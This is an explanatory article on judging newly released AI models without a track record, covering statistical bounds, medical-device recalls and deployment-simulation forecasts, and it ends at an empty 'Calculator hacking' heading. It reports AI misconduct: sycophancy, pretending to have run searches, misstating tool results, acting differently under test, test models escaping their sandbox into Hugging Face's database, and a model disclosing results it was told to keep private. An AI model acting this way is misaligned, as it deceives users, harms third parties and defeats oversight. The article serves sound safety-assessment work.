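# The cold-start problem: assessing new AI systems that have no track record

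## What is the cold-start problem?

The cold-start problem is the difficulty of judging a system that has little or no history of real use. Every newly released AI model has this problem. On release day, the developer has test results, sometimes thousands of them, but almost no observations of ordinary people using the model. Companies, officials and users still start deciding that day how far to trust it.

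An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is an example. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran its usual automated tests, had in-house experts talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one. The scores generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. A few experts thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation) that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

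The tests used far fewer queries than ChatGPT received that weekend. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of an evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It received 1 billion queries a day in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*, and later more than 2.5 billion. Those totals cover every model in ChatGPT, but if the updated GPT-4o answered only a tenth of the lower figure, it received 100 million messages a day.

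Volume only partly explains the failure, though. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured sycophancy, so running ten times as many of the same tests would probably have missed the problem too. Real users included people who wanted deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says was less common even a year earlier.

### Where the term comes from

The term comes from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products based on users' ratings. *EigenRec* (2015), a paper on one such algorithm, defines it as the difficulty of making reliable recommendations when ratings are lacking at the start. *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2023) separates three situations: a new community, where the service has just opened; a new user, who has rated little or nothing; and a new item, which nobody has rated. A new AI model is most like a new item, because plenty of people are ready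 to try it but none of them has an opinion of it yet.

The obvious remedy for a new item in a recommender system is to borrow the ratings of similar items, but *Addressing the Item Cold-start Problem by Attribute-driven Active Learning* (2018) shows how that can go wrong. The film *Taken 3* shared its genres, its screenwriters and many of its actors with *Taken*, so an algorithm that relies on these attributes would recommend it to everyone who liked the earlier film. Viewers' ratings of the sequel peaked lower, at 6. Anyone who expects a new AI model to behave like its predecessor is making the same kind of assumption. To find out when a cold start is over, Višňovský, Kaššák and colleagues (2021), in *The Cold-start Problem*, looked for the smallest number of ratings that lets a system place a new user in the right group.

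Researchers on trust and reputation systems, which help software agents choose whom to deal with, use the term for a problem closer to the one about AI models. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) describes it as agents' difficulty in assessing a newcomer they have never dealt with. The remedies it reviews include judging the newcomer by agents that look similar, which the field calls stereotyping, and giving it a provisional trust value, such as the average, until agents have experience with it. More is at stake than an evening wasted on a poor film recommendation, because another agent is counting on the service provider to complete a task.

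*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, June 2026) uses "cold start" to mean the start of a conversation, rather than a new system's lack of a track record. Sun, Liu and Weng tested seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found them least safe at the very start of a conversation. Their safety rates rose by 9 to 52 percentage points once they had worked through 20 ordinary tasks. A model that has been in use for years could therefore show this gap in every new conversation.

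### The four parts of a track record

A new model lacks a track record. A track record is the observed successes and failures of one identified system in real use, together with the amount and kind of use that produced them. To support a conclusion, it needs an identified version, a defined failure, a measured exposure (the amount of use, in conversations, tasks, miles or another stated unit) and a known usage distribution (the mix of users, requests and settings). Suppose a vendor offers a hospital an AI assistant and reports "no incidents in six months". If any one of the four is missing, the hospital can't draw a sound conclusion from that report.

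OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all under the same name. Six months without incident under a name like that may cover two or three different models, and the hospital would get only the latest. Smaller changes matter too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI of its own GPT-5 series, found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more within the life of one model than between that model and the next. It adds that changes to the system prompt complicate the comparison, but those are also changes to the product that its name doesn't reveal.

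A claim of six months without an incident also depends on what the vendor counts as an incident. If it counts only formal complaints, there may have been none because nobody knew where to complain. Williams and colleagues fixed a written grading procedure for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the results. During one fortnight in March 2026, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe assistance on self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, and in 322 of every 100,000 it presented as true something that its own reasoning had marked as untrue. The failure rate therefore differs by a factor of nearly ninety depending on which of these counts as a failure.

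Six months in service can also involve very little use. If forty nurses each use the assistant once a week, they produce about a thousand conversations in that time, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would most likely not have appeared. A popular consumer product reaches 10,000 conversations within hours.

The vendor's six months without reported problems may also reflect use by billing clerks, who don't ask about drug doses. Even when a product serves the same public, the way people use it changes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), with data up to July 2025, found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. OpenAI also reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

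For comparison, the following record has all four parts. Williams and colleagues measured "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The version was GPT-5.4 Thinking. The exposure was a sample of about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, and the rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies. The usage distribution was ChatGPT traffic from people who let OpenAI use their data, excluding business accounts and conversations with attached files. A law firm that plans to give the model contracts all day can tell from these exclusions that the record doesn't cover its kind of use.

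### What an assessor has on the first day

None of this exists on the day of release, but the assessor does have some evidence. OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives a good idea of what evidence is available.

Most of it is tests. Many use difficult conversations from real traffic, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use. The rates help rank Astra against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but are a poor basis for estimating how often a hospital would have problems.

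Similar systems are a second source of evidence for the assessor. OpenAI had Astra work in a simulation through more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol, a similar system, for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This comparison is useful provided that the assessor knows how Sol behaved and that Astra has no new faults of its own.

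Astra also had a restricted deployment inside OpenAI before more of the staff could use it as a coding agent. Those were real users, but they were engineers at an AI company, and few of them will have asked it about medical symptoms such as a rash.

The last source of evidence is the developer's own history. OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-4o update within days and promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch. That is evidence of how the company reacts when something goes wrong, but only indirect evidence about the next model.

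Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The missing evidence comes from use, mainly by showing how often each fault occurs under the real mix of requests and by exposing faults that nobody had thought to define. One such fault was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues argue that OpenAI could have caught it before release by having the new model answer old conversations. They may well be right, so new tests may be able to find some faults that previously came to light only in use. But their method regenerates only one reply in each conversation, so it may miss what happens when a person and a model adapt to each other over many turns.

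### How much a clean test run proves

Some arithmetic puts a number on the gap between tests and use. Let p be the failure rate, the probability that one use ends in the defined failure, and suppose that uses are independent, so that one outcome has no bearing on the next. A single use goes well with probability 1−p, two in a row with probability (1−p)², and n in a row with probability

(1−p)^n.

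A model that fails once in 1,000 uses therefore has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a single failure.

We can reverse this calculation to get an upper bound on p by finding the failure rate at which a clean run of n tests would have only a 5% chance. That means solving (1−p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

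After 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. Even a rate that low would mean 300,000 failures over 100 million conversations. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 0.3%.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 1,000 tests cleanly | Expected failures in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 300,000 |
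| 0.1% | 37% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 1,000 |

A clean run of 1,000 rules out the model in the top row but barely distinguishes between the bottom two, although one of them fails ten times as often as the other. Larger samples have the same limit at lower failure rates. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, according to the formula.

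The rule of three is optimistic in two ways. It treats every query as equally risky, but Jones and colleagues found that the probability of a bad answer varies greatly between queries. They therefore write the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ), with a separate probability for each query. When all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to 1 − (1−p)^n. Much of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities of failure, and a small test set may contain none of them. This problem remains even if the tests come from exactly the same mix of requests as real use. If the mix differs, 3/n bounds the failure rate only for the mix that was tested.

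The rule of three also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Williams and colleagues were more careful when they looked for unknown kinds of misbehaviour in their 700,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new fault only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such faults at once. Under these assumptions, they could exclude only faults more frequent than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given a bound nearly seven times as tight.

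To say there is a 95% chance that the true failure rate lies below some value, an assessor needs a prior, the probabilities they give to the possible failure rates before seeing the evidence. The 95% bound is calculated without a prior, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies below it. The assessor gets from the prior to a posterior, the probabilities after seeing the evidence, by weighting each possible rate p by the probability of the observed results at that rate. For a clean run, that weight is (1−p)^n.

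Suppose an assessor thinks a new model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.3% or 0.01%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, she gives the higher rate a probability of about 5%. A colleague who has seen this developer's earlier products starts by giving the higher rate a probability of 90%, and after the same tests and equally correct arithmetic, he still gives it 33%.

Assessors sometimes use a standard prior to avoid choosing their own. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys prior, which gives an average posterior failure rate of (K+½)/(N+1) after K failures in N trials. After 1,000 tests with no failures, that rate is about 0.05%, or about 50,000 failures in 100 million conversations. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing, gives (K+1)/(N+2), or about 100,000 failures.

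## Is early deployment the riskiest period?

An assessor knows least about a system in its first weeks of use. The evidence is mixed on whether the system also fails most often, or does most of its damage, in those weeks.

### A bound with two parts

Aircraft and nuclear plants are required to fail so rarely that no one can demonstrate the required rate by testing beforehand. Engineers therefore base their safety claims largely on careful design and checking, and these claims are occasionally badly wrong, as with the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) calculates how much risk a new system carries when the assessor admits that its safety claim may be wrong.

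Suppose the developer claims that the probability of failure in one use is at most qL (L for low), and the assessor gives this claim a probability of at least pL. If the claim is wrong, the failure rate is higher than qL, but she is sure that it is no higher than qH. Her estimate of the risk at the next use is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, so it is at most

pL·qL + (1−pL)·qH.

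Bishop and colleagues take a claim of one failure in a billion uses, 99% confidence in it, and a worst case of one in 1,000:

0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−5.

The possibility that the claim is true contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The 1% chance that it is false contributes one in 100,000, which is nearly all of the total. The bound is therefore ten thousand times the rate the developer claimed.

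A developer who went on to prove a rate of one in a trillion would shrink only the part that is already negligible. Other improvements do help:

| Change to the example | Bound on the risk at the next use |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Claimed rate falls from 10^−9 to 10^−12 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Confidence in the claim rises from 99% to 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Worst case falls from 10^−3 to 10^−4 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
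| A fallback claim of 10^−6 holds with 90% probability if the main claim fails | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

An independent team that rechecks the developer's reasoning can raise confidence. A second layer of defence can lower the worst case. For example, if a pharmacist checks every dose that a hospital's AI assistant suggests, a bad suggestion is less likely to reach a patient. Bishop and colleagues recommend both layered defences and chains of fallback claims.

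However, the doubt contributes more than the claim only if qH/qL is greater than pL/(1−pL). At 99% confidence, this means the worst-case rate must be more than 99 times the claimed rate. Chatbot developers rarely have grounds to claim a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion. If a developer instead claims one failure in 10,000 conversations, with 90% confidence and a worst case of one in 1,000, the claim contributes 0.00009 and the doubt 0.0001. The two are about equal, and proving a tenfold lower rate would cut the total by more than 40%. The argument is strongest when the claimed rate is very low and nobody can rule out a much higher one.

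The bound also describes an average, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. In the example, a risk of one in 100,000 comes to an average of 1,000 failures over 100 million uses. But there is a 99% chance that the claim is true and the expected number of failures is at most 0.1, and a 1% chance of up to 100,000 failures. The outcomes differ this much because the hidden fault is either present in all the uses or absent from all of them.

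The values of pL and qH come from judgement. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims have been wrong, and how badly.

### How clean use lowers the bound

Each use without a failure makes a high failure rate less believable. A system that fails once in ten uses would almost never complete 1,000 uses without a failure, so after such a run the assessor can dismiss that rate. But if she still treated it as the only alternative to the developer's claim, she would conclude that almost no risk remained and overlook lower failure rates that could easily have produced the same run.

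She therefore has to look for a new worst case as the record grows. A failure rate q adds to her estimate in proportion to q itself and to (1−q)^n, the chance that a system with that rate would have survived n uses. High values of q fail on the second count and low values do little harm. The most damaging value lies close to 1/n. After 1,000 clean uses, in other words, the thing to worry about is a system that fails about once in 1,000. Writing q for that value, the bound becomes

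[pL·qL·(1−qL)^n + (1−pL)·q·(1−q)^n] / [pL·(1−qL)^n + (1−pL)·(1−q)^n].

Bishop and colleagues, who call this reasoning conservative Bayesian inference, illustrate it with 80% confidence in a claim of one failure in 100,000. They find that about 1,000 clean uses bring the bound down to one in 10,000. The formula gives a similar result. With n = 1,000 and q = 0.0011, the numerator is about 0.000081 and the denominator about 0.86, which gives 0.000094. For other numbers of clean uses, and an assessor who initially rules out nothing in the bad case (qH = 1), the same calculation gives the following.

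| Clean uses so far | Bound on the risk at the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 54,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 92,000 |

The first 100 uses improve the bound more than two hundredfold, and the next 900 improve it about ninefold. After that, it slowly approaches the claimed one in 100,000 but never reaches it. A stronger claim would have made little difference early on. If the developer had claimed one in a billion with the same 80% confidence, the bound after 1,000 clean uses would still be about one in 12,000.

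How long the early period lasts depends on how quickly people use the product. ChatGPT, at a billion queries a day, gets through 1,000 in less than a tenth of a second, while an airliner needs months or years for 1,000 flights. But the calculation requires uses that somebody knows went well, and for a popular AI model, finding out what happened in the conversations is the slow part. ChatGPT had answered an enormous number of messages before OpenAI concluded that the April 2025 update had made the model flatter people.

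### Uncertainty, failure rate and total harm

People who call early deployment the riskiest period may mean that uncertainty, the failure rate, or total harm is greatest then. Bishop and colleagues' argument supports only the claim about uncertainty. Suppose the true failure rate of the system in the table is one in 100,000 from the first day and never changes. The bound still falls from one in 5 to one in 92,000 because the assessor has learned more about the system.

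The failure rate itself falls only if something changes. The developer may repair faults as users report them, or users may learn what to avoid. A change in the mix of users can also raise or lower the rate, since some people use a system more dangerously than others.

The average failure rate of a group of products can fall with age even if no single product improves. If 20 of 100 new products are faulty and customers gradually drop those 20, the average failure rate among the products still in use goes down. A regulator who sees failures concentrated in the first year can't tell from that alone whether individual products became safer or customers stopped using the faulty ones.

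Total harm depends on exposure and severity as well as failure rate. If a model's failure rate falls tenfold over a year while its use grows a thousandfold, it will cause a hundred times as many failures a day by the end of the year. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, by contrast, had very high exposure from the start. A developer who limits the first release keeps early harm down even when the failure rate is high.

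### When manufacturers recall AI medical devices

Medicine has some of the best data on timing, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the dates of device clearances and recalls. In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall database (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research had reported for all devices cleared through 510(k), the main route for these AI devices.

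That percentage exaggerates the early peak. If the FDA cleared a device in early 2024, any recall by November 2024 was necessarily an early one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limited follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. Their count of recalls also gives extra weight to devices with many recalls, and the recalled devices averaged three each.

Their survival analysis deals with both problems. It records only the first recall of each device, and at every age it counts only devices the researchers could follow for that long. The researchers report the share of devices without a recall after one, three and five years, from which one can work out how fast first recalls arrived.

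| Time since clearance | Still without a recall at the end | First recalls per year among devices without one |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Years 2 and 3 | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 91.8% | 0.9% |

On these figures, a device is nearly four times as likely to have its first recall in its first year as in its fifth. Hospitals probably use most devices more in later years than in the first, and if so, the rate of first recalls per use would fall even more steeply. But a mixture of sound and faulty products would also produce this pattern. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so it may have missed faults that those updates fixed.

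Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found less sign of an early peak. They followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised between November 1995 and August 2024, and 43 of them had a recall. The median time to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of the recalls fell between 263 and 1,092 days. More than half of the recalled devices therefore got through their first year. (The same sample and the same 43 recalls appear in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so its median of 1.2 years is not a second confirmation.)

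Ren and colleagues also fitted a Weibull model, in which the chance of a recall at age t is proportional to t^(α−1). This risk falls with age if α is below 1, stays constant if α equals 1, and rises if α is above 1. For a typical device with no clinical study and no reported problems, they estimated the cumulative probability of a recall at 0.42% after 30 days, 1.23% after 90, 2.47% after 180 and 4.91% after 365. That is about 0.4% for every 30 days throughout the year, so α must be very close to 1. However, the estimates are imprecise. The one-year figure has a 95% interval from 1.63% to 16.81%, and with only 43 recalls the analysis could easily miss a moderate early peak. The modeled risk also can't rise and then fall, so the model would smooth out a peak at six months.

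Together, the two studies modestly support the idea that the first year is riskier than the fourth or fifth, but they give no reason to think that the first month is riskier than the eleventh. Recall dates also record when a company acted, which may be long after the device began to fail.

The recall studies do support the part of the two-part bound that concerns confidence in the claim. In Ren and colleagues' sample, 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, against 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues estimate that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Neither study shows that the missing tests caused the recalls, but a hospital would be sensible to give a lower pL to a device that nobody has tried on patients. The overall share of recalled devices, 5% to 6%, is also a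 rough hint of how often clearance misses a problem, though many recalls concern faults much milder than a catastrophic failure.

### What incident databases can tell about timing

Chatbots have no recall register. The nearest substitutes are public databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and researchers build mainly from news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,001 incidents from three of these databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. It records the kind of harm, who suffered it, where it arose and which organisations provided or deployed the system. It does not record when the system was released, so readers cannot work out from its data how long after release each incident happened. Even the date of the harm is often missing. Of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could compare with company filings, 1,036 had a known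 starting date. For the other 865, they had to use the date under which the database listed the case.

Faults can go undiscovered for a long time. *Evaluation Blindness*, a 2026 study of failures in measuring AI systems, collected 36 incidents that outsiders could verify. It reports that in 19 of them no monitoring alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Detection took minutes to hours for one class of failure and months for another. The sample is small and leans towards serious cases that reached courts or regulators, but it is enough to show that a cluster of discoveries in the first weeks needn't mean that failures were concentrated in that period.

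Self-driving cars are the exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report both their collisions and the miles they drive. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database, one of the three collections that Allmendinger and colleagues used. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). From January 2019 to February 2025, the companies reported at least one collision every month, while the database recorded none in more than half of those months. Press coverage, which the database relies on, is evidently a poor guide to when failures happen.

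Abraham and colleagues used the mileage to separate the failure rate from exposure. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database stayed about level. Incidents per million miles drifted downwards, which fits the idea that a technology fails less as it matures. But the p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. The monthly figures also cover the whole industry and combine miles driven with old and new versions of the software, so even a clear decline wouldn't show that each version fails most often when new.

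### Faults that came to light within days

Single cases can at least be dated exactly. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update for free users by 29 April 2025, less than a week after releasing it, and expected to finish withdrawing it for paying users later that day.

The other well-known case of 2025 developed faster. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts that Elon Musk's company xAI changed some of the code around its chatbot, Grok, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that the team was seeing undesired responses by the next morning. Grok, which runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and spread antisemitic stereotypes. The change had accidentally restored old instructions that made Grok take its cue from users'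 posts, including extremist ones. It was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

Neither product was new. GPT-4o was almost a year old, and The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". An assessor who dated the risky period from the launch of the product or the model would have placed both incidents well outside it. Both incidents followed a recent change. The early period begins again, at least in part, whenever the developer changes the model or the code and instructions around it.

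Both cases fit the view that failures come early, but both failures were also easy to notice. Grok's praise of Hitler was obvious, and millions of people were reading its posts. Flattery was nearly as visible once users began to compare screenshots. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice to older patients could do so for a year without anyone noticing. Reviewers, hobbyists and journalists also test a new model hardest in its first days, and they look for the faults they already know. Failures are therefore found early partly because people look for them early. Early discovery is still useful, since developers can only fix the faults that someone has found.

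### The honeymoon effect

The best evidence that some dangers start low and grow comes from computer security. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. For each release, they measured the time until somebody published the first exploitable vulnerability and the time from the first to the second. They expected the first gap to be shorter, because a new release still has all its easy flaws.

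Clark and colleagues found that the gap between release and the first vulnerability was longer than the gap between the first and second vulnerabilities in 431 of the 700 releases (62%). The median time to the first vulnerability was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first gap to the second was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases alone. If vulnerabilities turned up at random at a steady rate, the first gap would be longer only about half the time and the median ratio would be 1. They call the quiet period after release the honeymoon.

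Their explanation is that attackers need time to learn a new system. Of the first vulnerabilities found after each release, 77% also affected earlier versions. They can't have been very easy to find, or somebody would have found them before. The honeymoon ratio was nearly twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code that attackers already knew. Researchers and attackers found 28 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year, and 119 in the year when its successor Vista was new and XP had been out for six years.

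In the same study, however, about a fifth of new releases shipped with a security hole that was already public, so an attacker could use it on the first day. When Clark and colleagues included these cases, the median honeymoon shrank to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the typical release no longer had any advantage. A new AI model could also have no quiet period if a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards) that worked on the previous model still works on the new one, because attackers would have nothing to learn.

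Clark and colleagues cite classic and recent studies in which users report ordinary bugs fastest immediately after release and more slowly later. Users run into these bugs simply by using the product, so more use means quicker discovery, and the developer repairs the common ones first. Security flaws differ because they do no harm until someone looks for them, and that person gets better with practice.

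An AI model has both sorts of fault. Flattery is like an ordinary bug because people encounter it without trying. Help with fraud is closer to a vulnerability, since somebody has to want it and work out how to get it. A first month with no sign of either fault is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't flatter users, if someone is reading the conversations, but much weaker evidence that it won't help with fraud.

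### Misuse that grows with practice

The little evidence on AI misuse also suggests that it grows over time. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses data from Shen and colleagues on the number of jailbreak prompts. The number climbed while the system stayed the same, until the developer's update in June reversed the trend, at least for a while.

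The share of AI incidents that someone caused on purpose has risen every year since 2021, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. That trend mixes old systems with new ones and depends on what journalists choose to cover, so it is only weak evidence of how risk changes with a system's age.

Deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people's faces or voices, have a longer history. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted for media attention and tool availability, using the stars that users give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy for use. The adjusted level of incidents stayed low for five years, rose sharply in March 2022 and remained high for the following 43 months. Someone judging the technology by its first three years would have thought it fairly harmless.

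Better software also arrived during those years, so fraudsters' growing skill doesn't explain all of the rise. GitHub stars are also a weak measure of how many people make deepfakes. But the timing is hard to reconcile with a general rule that harm peaks soon after release. The deepfake case also shows that quick correction isn't always possible. OpenAI could withdraw its update in a few days because it ran the only copy, but nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have already copied.

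### Risk before release

For some systems, the dangerous period starts before public release. The news site Transformer reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents within a week, both involving internal models or variants it had never offered to the public. In one, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In the other, a model published test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. OpenAI withdrew that model from internal use, strengthened its safeguards and then resumed using it.

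Developers have always tested unfinished products, and accidents during testing usually hurt only the testers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares the Hugging Face case, in which the company had not agreed to take part in the test, to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers.

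The two-part bound also applies before release, but outsiders then depend on a different claim, the developer's assurance that the test environment will hold. Models in testing may be more capable than anything on sale, and some lack the safeguards of the public version, so qH can be higher in testing than it ever is afterwards. Low exposure gives some protection, because a company's staff and test programs use a model far less than the public would, but it gives little protection against a failure that needs to happen only once to do serious harm.

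Such incidents rarely enter the public record. Only 2% of the cases in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* happened before deployment. This may be partly because early testing is mostly harmless, but outsiders also rarely learn what happens inside a lab unless the company tells them. According to Transformer, OpenAI apparently waited at least ten weeks to disclose that its model had published the test results. A customer who asked about the model's record during those weeks would not have learned of the incident.

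## How well can behaviour be forecast before release?

Most pre-release tests use deliberately difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues give three reasons why failure counts on such prompts are a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use. The prompts may miss the situations that cause trouble, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in April 2025. They are unrepresentative because testers picked them for their difficulty. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

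Testing a model on difficult prompts can be misleading even about whether a behaviour will become more or less common in real use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use, help with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues propose an alternative called deployment simulation, in which the new model answers real conversations that people had with an older one. Suppose GPT-5.2 is in service and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and keeps each conversation only up to and including the drawn message. If a tenant wrote six messages about a dispute with her landlord and OpenAI draws the fourth, GPT-5.4 receives her first four messages with GPT-5.2's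 first three answers, and writes the fourth answer.

An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI adds any that matter to its list, writes an instruction for each item telling a grading model what to count, and freezes the instructions. The forecast is the share of simulated answers that the grader marks.

After the release, the same grader reviews a sample of GPT-5.4's real conversations. The developer can then check whether the audit missed a new fault, whether the rate of each known fault rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. Few other safety tests give the developer a numerical prediction that can be compared with real use.

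### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, then GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. They finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, so they couldn't adjust them to fit. But they had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, and the final forecasts date from 20 April 2026, when the model had been in use for weeks. OpenAI therefore didn't have these exact figures when it decided to release GPT-5.4.

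The main comparison is with the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards. The prompts cover nine of the content categories. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), barely better than chance.

Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where every model had an error rate of 0.0%, so the test couldn't rank them. Without those three cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the prompts 7. The simulation still does better, but there are only ten cases, all from one company's models.

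Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 forecasts, measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

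The typical error is easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median at a factor of 1.5. If a fault really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to useless:

| Misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Actual rate per 100,000 replies | Error factor |
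|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marked as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

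The forecast about tool results is the most convincing. GPT-5.2 had misstated or invented them in 65 of every 100,000 replies, and the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would roughly triple.

Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A developer who relied on them would have expected the model to behave better after release than it did.

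### Calculator hacking

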